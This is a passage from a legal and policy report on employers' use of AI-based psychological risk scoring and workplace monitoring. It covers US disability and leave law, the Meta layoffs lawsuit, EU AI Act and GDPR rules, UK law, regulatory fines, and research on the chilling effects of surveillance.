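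A psychological risk score complicates the question of whether an employer knew about a disability. A single flag that is more likely wrong than right does not give the employer that knowledge. But an employee could argue that repeated flags, together with missed deadlines and a request for time off, gave the employer reason to know. Employers accused of disability discrimination often reply that the decision maker was unaware of the disability, which is less convincing if that person was shown a depression score. After a suicide or an attack, relatives and victims may also ask what the employer did about an earlier flag. An employer that has defended its scores as reliable enough to justify an examination will have difficulty arguing later that it learned nothing from them because they were unreliable.

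### The Meta layoffs lawsuit

The pending lawsuit against Meta tests several of these rules and involves the same kind of workplace data. It concerns productivity scores, and reports of the complaint do not describe any attempt by Meta to infer employees' mental health.

In April 2026, Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10 percent of its workforce. On July 13, 26 employees sued anonymously in federal court in Oakland, California. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports their allegation that Meta used a "constellation" of internal AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. One system allegedly drew continuously on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email from company devices. Others included a language-model assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained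 on employees' own communications and documents, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and AI-assisted performance reviews.

The plaintiffs' main complaint is that Meta kept scoring them while they were on leave. Each of the 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for disability, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*. They argue that a person on leave cannot build up such a score, and that Meta neither adjusted the scores nor paused the system for an individual review. About half had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving, including eight women on maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men on parental leave. Meta's own provider had approved another plaintiff's leave for a serious health condition. He says a manager warned him that taking the leave would get him selected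 for the layoffs.

The complaint makes 21 claims under federal and state laws. Besides disability and leave claims, it alleges disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and isn't necessary for the job. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that counting absences as poor performance hurts women more than men because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

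Meta disputes nearly all of this. Linh Doan, a Meta human resources director, stated in a declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan added that AI made no selection decision and that no plaintiff was selected because of leave, disability or another protected characteristic.

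Both accounts could be partly true. Past performance ratings are on Meta's list, and the plaintiffs allege that AI tools helped with performance reviews. If activity data lowered a rating and a manager then relied on that rating, a person made the decision but the absence still affected it. The parties have not yet tested this factual question in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

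The plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick for a temporary restraining order to keep them employed while arbitrators consider their claims, and he refused. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win, because the two sides' declarations conflicted so sharply. He also concluded that the loss of jobs, health coverage, leave and shares did not justify an emergency order, because an arbitrator could later award money for those losses.

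Four of the plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored. Once laid off, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick called this harm "more than speculation" and ordered Meta to provide more information before he ruled on it. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported on July 21 that Orrick wanted the company to explain those four layoffs. The other separations were due to start the next day.

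By September, lawyers were studying the case. Starr, in *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, describes it as a guide for plaintiffs on what evidence to preserve and how to build such a claim. But the case may never produce a public ruling on activity scores, because arbitration is usually private. The court's refusal to grant the restraining order should not reassure other employers much, because that decision rested largely on whether money could repair the harm and did not settle whether the scoring was legal.

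### Leave, organising, outside vendors and private messages

Several other federal laws can also apply, including the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives eligible employees of larger employers up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons that include their own serious health condition. Regulations forbid employers to count that leave as a negative factor in decisions such as promotion or discipline. A score that drops during leave and stays in someone's annual average could count the leave against them without any manager intending it. A buyer can check for this by running the software on made-up data for an employee who is absent for six weeks and otherwise performs normally.

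Labour law is a particular problem for tools that look for disgruntlement. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. If five colleagues complain angrily to each other about understaffing, a sentiment tool may flag all five. An employer that monitors or punishes them for complaining together risks breaking the law. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed a stricter approach to intrusive electronic monitoring. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the Act still protects group complaints.

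The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply if an outside company assembles information about workers and sells reports to employers. An employer would then need a worker's written permission to obtain a report, and would have to give the worker a copy before acting on it. Workers could also dispute mistakes, which would help those who were falsely flagged. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that the law can cover algorithmic worker scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. The law is less likely to cover software that an employer runs itself on its own records.

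Communications privacy law gives employees less protection than many of them expect. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages and breaking into stored ones, but it has exceptions for consent and for the provider of a communication system, so an employer with a clear policy can usually read messages on its own accounts. Opening an employee's personal email account without permission is much riskier, and some states require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording. These laws mostly govern how an employer obtains a message and do little to limit what it may infer from the message, so the ADA is the more important check.

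### What the federal agencies withdrew

In early 2025, the EEOC and the Labor Department took down most of their advice on AI at work. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) links the removals to President Trump's orders reversing the previous administration's AI policy. The EEOC removed its 2022 document on AI and the ADA, its 2024 fact sheet on wearables, and its 2023 document on AI and Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Labor Department removed a set of best practices and a bulletin on how using AI could violate leave and wage laws. By 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EEOC's page on AI and the ADA contained little more than broken links and a video.

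The 2022 document is the greatest loss for this subject. According to the Justice Department's summary, it explained how the ADA applies to software that assesses applicants and employees, including when employers must offer accommodations. Cooley does not list the 2000 guidance on medical examinations among the removals. The withdrawals also did not change the statutes, because an agency cannot repeal an Act of Congress. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is still whether it measures what the job requires. She chaired the EEOC when it issued the wearables fact sheet, so she is defending her own approach, but the text of the Act supports her on this point.

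Enforcement has changed more than the law. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, promised to "fully and robustly comply", as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports. The agency has since sent the White House a plan to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Littler (2026) counts about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits nationwide, across all kinds of discrimination, in the year to September 2026. An employee with a complaint about a risk score is therefore likely to need a private lawyer. Workers can still sue for disparate impact themselves, as the Meta plaintiffs have.

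### State rules

State law now provides some of the most specific rules, and four states show how much they vary.

California comes closest to regulating psychological scoring directly. Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. A computerised test likely to elicit information about a disability can be an unlawful medical inquiry under these regulations, and employers must keep data from these systems for four years. Separate privacy regulations took effect in January 2026 for larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They require a risk assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer any of a list of traits, including mental health, from systematic observation of its employees. From January 2027, these businesses must also give notice, and in some cases a chance to opt out, when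 automated technology replaces human judgement in important employment decisions.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions, even if the discrimination is unintentional. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these decisions.

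Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious of the four. Cooley says it would require employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and assess high-risk systems every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they considered changes, so an employer should check the current text before relying on the original duties.

New York State requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new staff written notice and have them acknowledge it. Employers need not disclose in the notice what they infer from the data. New York City also requires independent bias audits of some automated tools for hiring and promotion. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so a tool could pass even if it gave lower scores to everyone with depression.

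In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot invalidate a state statute. If a court struck down a state's AI rules, the state's ordinary disability law would still apply to a risk score.

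## Checking the system against European and UK law

Whether the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a system depends first on the kind of data it uses, whereas under the ADA much depends on whether a score amounts to a medical examination. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, such as facial images, voice recordings or typing patterns. The European Commission does not apply the ban to software that infers emotions from the wording of a message. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both kinds of software and is the bigger obstacle for products that read messages.

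### The ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so both the vendor and the employer can break it. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

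The limit to biometric data comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which take it from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" for consistency. The article itself does not mention biometric data, and the guidelines do not bind courts, so an employee's lawyer could argue that the article, read literally, covers written messages too. But the Act's preamble does refer to biometric data in explaining the ban, which supports the Commission's reading.

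On that reading, the four most common kinds of signal divide as follows.

| Signal | Banned for inferring employees' emotions? | The Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Yes | A call centre may not track its staff's anger, but it may track its customers' anger |
| Facial video | Yes | A broadcaster may count how often a newsreader smiles, but an employer may not use a frown to infer that an employee is unhappy |
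| Keystroke rhythm | Yes | Software may not infer emotions from the way a person types |
| Wording of messages | No | Software may infer emotions from the content of written text |

An employer could therefore use a language model to search an angry email for signs of despair without breaching the ban, but could not look for them in the pauses between the writer's keystrokes. The ban would thus restrict workplace products based on the ETH Zurich experiment on typing and stress. Login times and calendar entries probably fall outside the ban too, because the Commission's examples of behavioural biometrics involve movements or bodily signals. A product that combines chat messages with voice or typing rhythm would presumably be covered.

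Autumn and Erudit, two of the wellbeing products described earlier, analysed text, so the ban would not have stopped them. It would stop an employer from analysing its staff's voices to look for burnout.

The meaning of "biometric data" is one of two unsettled points about the ban's scope. The GDPR limits the term to data that can identify a specific person. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission relies on this broader version. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that the AI Act's preamble requires readers to interpret the term in light of the GDPR. If a court applied the narrower definition, a stress detector that could not tell one typist from another might escape the ban.

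The other question is whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f), which mentions only emotions, also covers intentions. This matters for tools that look for people about to steal, resign or harm themselves. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions, and Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, supports a broad reading because the risk to workers is the same. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear.

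### The medical and safety exception

The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, so a wellbeing product may not qualify. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and states that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited", as would general monitoring of stress levels. The exception would allow, for example, a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions.

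The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, so an employer cannot use it to justify looking for thieves or fraudsters. The Commission would accept measuring the stress of someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if the stress itself creates a specific danger, but the employer could not use the data to judge that person's performance. The ban does not cover software that detects a driver's fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. Marassi points out that the Act never classifies stress, which has physical and mental symptoms, but infers from the guidelines that the Commission regards it as an emotion.

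Suicide prevention is the hardest case because its purpose is to protect life. The Commission says any use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, limited in time and scale, and preferable to less intrusive ways to achieve the same purpose. An employer that scanned everyone's voice would struggle to meet that test, because even models built on medical records wrongly flag far more people than they correctly identify, and offering confidential support to everyone is less intrusive.

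### Systems outside the ban

Article 5 also bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission applies this ban mainly to the police and to companies acting for them or under a specific legal duty. A company that assesses risks in its ordinary business to protect its own interests falls outside the ban if predicting crime is only incidental. The Commission's example concerns customers, but the same reasoning would probably protect an employer that uses insider-risk software to look for unusual downloads. A product that claimed to predict which employees will steal would be harder to defend, because predicting a specific crime would be its purpose.

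Even if no ban applies, the AI Act classes many workplace systems as high-risk, including those that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or to decide on promotions and dismissals. Vendors can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that a system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Scoring workers for psychological risk is profiling, so most of the products discussed here cannot use this exemption.

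The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, design it so that people can oversee it, and tell buyers how accurate it is. The employer must assign trained people to supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. An employee affected by an important decision can ask what role the system played. Under these duties, vendors would have to disclose much of what earlier sections advised buyers to ask for.

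The AI Act's duties for employment systems do not apply yet. Shortly before their original start date of 2 August 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that this moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a product in 2026 should therefore write the duties into the contract, since the law may never impose them on that version.

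The same regulation also extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a vendor check whether its system's errors affect some groups, such as employees with disabilities, more than others.

### Whether an inferred mental state is health data

The GDPR already applies to all these products. It prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include data about physical or mental health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A diagnosis in a personnel file is clearly health data, but it is less clear whether a score that software computes from messages and logins also counts.

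In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, receive the same protection as data that reveal it directly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, in a declaration that an ethics commission would publish online. A reader could use the partner's name to work out his sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

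Two later judgments weaken the argument that a vendor's score is not health data because it is only a guess. In a 2023 case about Meta's data collection, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. On this reasoning, a mistaken flag for depression is still health data about the healthy employee. An employer that scores 10,000 people for depression probably processes health data about all of them, including those it never flags.

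None of these cases involved workplace software, and a partner's name or an order for medicine reveals a sensitive fact more directly than a late login does. The argument is strongest when a product is designed to detect a mental condition. It is much weaker for a PRODIGAL score, though a manager who wrote "possibly bipolar" beside the score would create health data.

### Why consent rarely works, and what remains

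Explicit consent is one of the exceptions for health data, but it is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it without being disadvantaged. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection regulators, said in 2020 that employers' reliance on consent is problematic because employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse. An employer may also see a refusal as a sign that something is wrong. Consent might still be valid for an optional service run by an outside provider that never tells the employer who has joined, but not for software that reads every employee's messages by default.

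For ordinary personal data, an employer can often rely instead on its "legitimate interests". It must name the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the employees' rights. Recording large downloads from a confidential database can pass this test because the interest is specific and the data are limited. But legitimate interests are not among the exceptions that allow the processing of health data, so an employer that scores employees for depression must also meet one of those exceptions.

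Two exceptions come closest to permitting the system. The first covers processing that is necessary to meet duties under employment law, if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it and includes safeguards. An employer might cite its duty to protect health and safety, but it would have to show that this duty requires scoring individuals rather than reducing workloads or running an anonymous survey. The second covers occupational medicine, including assessments of whether an employee is fit to work, if the processing is done by or under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. A company doctor could use this exception to assess a particular employee, but it would not justify a dashboard that shows line managers their staff's scores.

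A further exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. An employer could use this exception to tell paramedics what it knows about an unconscious employee, but not to search the workforce for people who might one day be suicidal.

### Impact assessments and automated decisions

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. EU regulators list nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A system that produces psychological risk scores has at least four, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses sensitive data and concerns employees, whom the regulators regard as vulnerable in relation to their employer. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate,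 and identify the risks and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before the processing begins.

This document should include the base-rate calculation, because an employer that omits the number of false flags it expects for each true one has not described the main risk. Including that figure may make it hard to call the system proportionate.

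Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, 2023) weakened a defence employers often use, that a human makes the final decision. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither company would have to meet the rule's requirements.

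A vendor that sends risk scores to employers is in a similar position to SCHUFA if low scores nearly always lead to promotion and high scores to suspension. If a high score led only to a reminder about counselling, the effect would probably not be serious enough. The practical test is how often managers depart from the score. If more than nine in ten flags are wrong, a manager who acts on most of them cannot be reviewing them properly.

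When Article 22 applies, an employer can rely only on contractual necessity, a specific law or explicit consent. For health data, the employer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In February 2025, in another credit-scoring case, the Court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula is not enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an employer should check the current text.

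### What regulators have punished

In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner imposed the largest relevant fine, €35,258,707.95, on the clothing retailer H&M for what managers at its service centre in Nuremberg had recorded about several hundred employees. The case involved no algorithm. The EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020) reproduces the commissioner's statement.

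From at least 2014, team leaders held "Welcome Back Talks" with staff returning from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences, and often recorded symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs through casual conversation, and stored some of this on a network drive that up to 50 other managers could read. The company combined the notes with detailed records of each person's work to build profiles for employment decisions.

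The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours. The commissioner then demanded the drive's contents, about 60 gigabytes of data. H&M apologised and agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation. Risk-scoring software could assemble similar profiles without anyone talking to the employees, who would have even less idea what the company knew.

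The Budapest Bank case is a closer precedent for automated scoring. The bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls for keywords and the speaker's emotional state, and used the results partly to rate staff performance. In February 2022 Hungary's regulator fined the bank 250 million forints, about €675,000, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

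The bank had rated the processing high-risk in its own impact assessment but offered no real solutions, and its privacy notice contained nothing substantive about voice analysis. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency and the right to object, among others. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the regulator also wanted the bank to weigh employees' interests separately from customers', because employees are in a subordinate position. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

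*Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (Lewis Silkin, 2022) reports that the regulator ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in calls unless it could prove that it had limited the data properly, completed a valid impact assessment and found a legal basis. The regulator did not rule that all such analysis is unlawful. Since February 2025, however, the AI Act has banned an employer from using such a system on employees, even if it meets those conditions.

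In a smaller case in December 2024, France's regulator fined a property company €40,000, partly because its software counted employees as idle when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for three to 15 minutes. The regulator objected that people may be working during such gaps, for instance in meetings or on the phone. The software did not assess anyone's mental state, so a product that treated the same gaps as signs of depression would need a much better justification.

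### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU has gone further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers. The Platform Work Directive (2024) bans platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. It also bans them from processing private conversations, inferring a worker's health or disability, or predicting whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

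Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one does not depend on biometric data and has no medical or safety exception. A platform could not defend a chat-reading tool by pointing out that it analyses only words. An office worker at an ordinary company has no equivalent protection against the same tool.

A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Shortly before the deadline, Germany's upper house of parliament was still calling on the government to present a draft bill, as Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe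 in *Employees without Employers*.

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot directly enforce a directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a worker who suffers a loss may be able to claim compensation from the state. The GDPR also still applies. But a courier in Berlin has to argue from general principles, without the specific ban that a courier in Milan can now rely on.

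### Works councils in Germany

German law also lets employees' representatives block a system before it starts. Staff in workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. Under section 87(1)(6) of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a wellbeing dashboard and even ordinary office software that logs activity.

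If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides. A council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead anyway. When a council has to assess an AI system, an outside expert legally counts as necessary, and the employer pays. The council can use that expert to run the checks in this report, and can insist on terms such as team-level results only, a minimum group size and a ban on using scores in discipline.

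A works council's agreement cannot make unlawful monitoring lawful. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a conciliation board's scheme to continuously record and analyse the individual work steps of claims staff at an insurance company. The stated aim was to measure their workload, which is close to what wellbeing vendors offer, but the court found the intrusion on the employees' personality rights too serious. In December 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that agreements between employers and works councils must meet the GDPR's requirements, including those for health data.

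In another 2017 case, the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer justify dismissing a programmer with evidence from a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. The employer had installed it without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious breach of duty. An employer that monitors everyone to find suspects may therefore be unable to use the evidence it collects.

### Monitoring and automated decisions in the UK

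The AI Act does not apply to a British employer's use of software on its British staff, so the UK has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. The Act can still apply to a UK company if it sells its system in the EU or if people use the system's results there. Within the UK, the main controls are equality law and the UK GDPR, a version of the EU law that Parliament kept after Brexit.

In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells employers to have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, and tell workers what they monitor and why. The ICO warns that consent is usually unsuitable because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers. It lists keystroke monitoring among the activities that require an impact assessment, and reserves covert monitoring for exceptional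 circumstances. In separate advice on AI, the ICO takes a position close to the Court of Justice's. It counts an inference about health as special category data if an organisation intends to treat someone differently because of it, even when the inference is uncertain.

In October 2022 the ICO's deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said he had yet to see emotion analysis technology develop in a way that met data protection requirements. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The company had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards would do, and had not offered staff a real alternative. The ICO is unlikely to accept the use of voice recordings to judge moods without strong evidence, given that it rejected fingerprints for timekeeping.

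UK law on automated decisions used to follow the EU's Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules. Since February 2026, an employer can make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement on most of the ordinary legal grounds, including legitimate interests. The employer must tell those affected, let them respond and challenge the decision, and provide human review if they ask for it.

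Parliament kept tighter limits on automated decisions that rely on special category data. These decisions still require explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in contract or law. A British employer has more freedom to automate decisions with a productivity score than with a depression score. This gives vendors a reason to describe their products as productivity tools and employees a reason to ask what else the software infers.

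### Discrimination by perception in the UK

The Equality Act 2010 protects people with a physical or mental impairment that has a substantial and long-term effect on their everyday activities. "Long-term" generally means at least twelve months. The Act also protects people whose employer treats them worse because it wrongly believes they have such a disability, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019).

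Lisa Coffey was a police constable in Wiltshire with mild hearing loss. Her hearing fell slightly short of the national recruitment standard, but she had passed a practical test and worked on front-line duties without difficulty. When she applied to transfer to Norfolk, a senior officer there rejected her, fearing she would end up on restricted duties. Coffey was not disabled and did not claim to be. The court held that the officer had still discriminated against her, because the officer believed her hearing loss was, or would become, serious enough to stop her doing the job.

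The employer does not have to consider the condition a "disability", but it must believe facts that would amount to one. A claim is therefore harder to make than under the ADA, which requires only a perceived impairment. A manager who takes an employee off a project after seeing a flag for "high stress this week" may have acted unfairly, but probably does not believe that the employee has a long-term condition. If the flag is for bipolar disorder and the manager assumes that the employee will never cope with the work, the manager is much closer to the officer in *Coffey*. *Coffey* also covers some situations where the employer believes that an existing condition will get worse.

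Employees with a disability have stronger claims. An employer may not treat them unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, such as late logins caused by medication, unless it can justify the treatment as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It also has a defence if it shows that it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. Earlier flags for depression would weaken that defence, as they would under the ADA.

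## Estimating how monitoring changes what employees say and do

A monitoring system that meets every legal requirement can still change the behaviour it records. Most accuracy tests treat that behaviour as fixed, but employees who know their employer is scoring them may write, talk and act differently.

People who hold back from lawful speech, help-seeking or other conduct because they expect someone to be watching show a chilling effect. At work it can take at least four forms:

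- **Not seeking help.** An employee with depression avoids the company counselling line in case the employer finds out.
- **Not speaking frankly.** A team stops admitting in the chat that a deadline is impossible.
- **Not organising or complaining.** Workers who would have objected together to understaffing keep quiet.
- **Performing good spirits.** An employee adds cheerful phrases to messages because software will score them.

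There are many studies of whether monitoring causes stress, some good evidence on help-seeking in a few occupations, and very little evidence on organising.

### What the pooled studies found

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples of people and expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

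| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and other counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These relationships are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce, and stress scores follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.11, about 54 percent of the monitored employees would be more stressed than the typical employee, compared with 46 percent of the unmonitored employees.

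The underlying correlation for stress also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average itself. If these correlations follow a bell curve, monitored people would be less stressed than others in roughly a quarter of settings. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that the averages may be small because opposing effects cancel out. For example, the same record of working hours might worry one employee and reassure another who wants credit for overtime.

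The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory sessions may be too short and unimportant to worry anyone. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But researchers usually chose whom to monitor in the laboratory, and did so in only three of the field studies. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful anyway, so some of the field correlation may come from the jobs and not the monitoring.

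The rule-breaking result appears to conflict with the claims of vendors who sell monitoring as a way to prevent misconduct. One explanation is that people who feel distrusted retaliate. HR Dive describes a Glassdoor report in which some workers said surveillance had led them to sabotage their organisation or look for another job. Another explanation is that employers install monitoring where misconduct is already common. The studies also relied on employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues, so they cannot show whether monitoring prevented serious theft.

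None of these four outcomes measures employee silence, so the meta-analysis is only indirect evidence of a chilling effect. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, long before employers could use language models to read company chat.

### Experiments on who is watching

In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) gave 886 people workplace scenarios that varied the social setting of the monitoring. According to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' university, FAU, people felt that monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being judged and accepted the monitoring less when managers could see the data. Wolff and colleagues still concluded that the social setting had limited influence overall. The participants were reacting to descriptions, so they might behave differently at work.

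One of the three field experiments in the meta-analysis measured real behaviour. Gosnell and colleagues monitored airline captains' fuel use and found that the captains saved more fuel when they had a target to meet. This result is encouraging for saving fuel, which was the airline's goal. A target for positive messages would be riskier, because a team can write more of them without feeling any better.

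Some of the best evidence that monitoring deters lawful behaviour comes from outside the workplace. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after news reports in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The study measured page views, so it does not rely on self-reports. Employees have a more immediate reason for caution than Wikipedia readers, because the person who sees their data may also decide on their promotions.

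### Why the 56 percent figure does not measure the effect

California Labor Lab's policy brief *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) cites a finding, published by the American Psychological Association, that 56 percent of electronically monitored workers say they feel stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of other workers. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, which is close to the figure from the field studies and has the same weakness.

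Monitoring may well explain part of the gap, but so could other factors. Employers tend to monitor closely in jobs with a fast pace and little freedom, such as warehouse work, which would be stressful even without monitoring. An employer that distrusts its staff may also treat them badly in other ways. Managers may introduce monitoring because a team is already in trouble. A worker under strain may be more likely to notice the monitoring, or to describe ordinary office software as surveillance. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after their employer starts monitoring, and compare them with similar workers whose employers don't. König calls for more long-term studies of this kind.

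Other surveys suggest that employees' beliefs about monitoring matter as well as the recording itself. *Digital Monitoring and Job Satisfaction*, which uses data from large German organisations, compares the automatic storage of work data with employees' feeling that someone is constantly watching them. Both were associated with lower job satisfaction, but the feeling of being watched had the stronger association. Unhappy employees may also be more likely to feel watched. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found lower satisfaction and commitment among those under close monitoring, which included recording chats and phone calls.

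If the chilling effect depends on employees believing they are monitored, secret monitoring might cause none until someone discovers it. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because secret records can come to light, as H&M's did. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told the trade publication *Human Resources Director* that an employer caught listening without explanation loses trust immediately and needs years to rebuild it. He has a commercial interest, but his warning is plausible.

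### What workers expect from wellbeing sensing and emotion recognition

Interviews can show how people think they would react to monitoring, but not how many would react that way. In 2022, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 33 people in the United States, Canada, the UK and India. Eleven worked in roles such as human resources, law and policy, eleven built AI or sensing products, and eleven were workers and managers whom such products would monitor. The researchers showed them four illustrated stories about wellbeing technology, all of which ended well for the employee. One story involved sensing emotions and social interactions.

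Even so, participants described several reasons to hide. One worker expected people to become more self-conscious if they knew software was analysing their messages. A participant in a legal role thought unwanted data sharing could discourage open communication with managers. Another worker feared a leak of emotional data could undermine the image an employee wanted to present and affect her chances of promotion. A fourth imagined a manager denying them an attractive project because the data showed too heavy a workload. The manager might mean well, but an employee who wanted the project would have a good reason to hide signs of fatigue.

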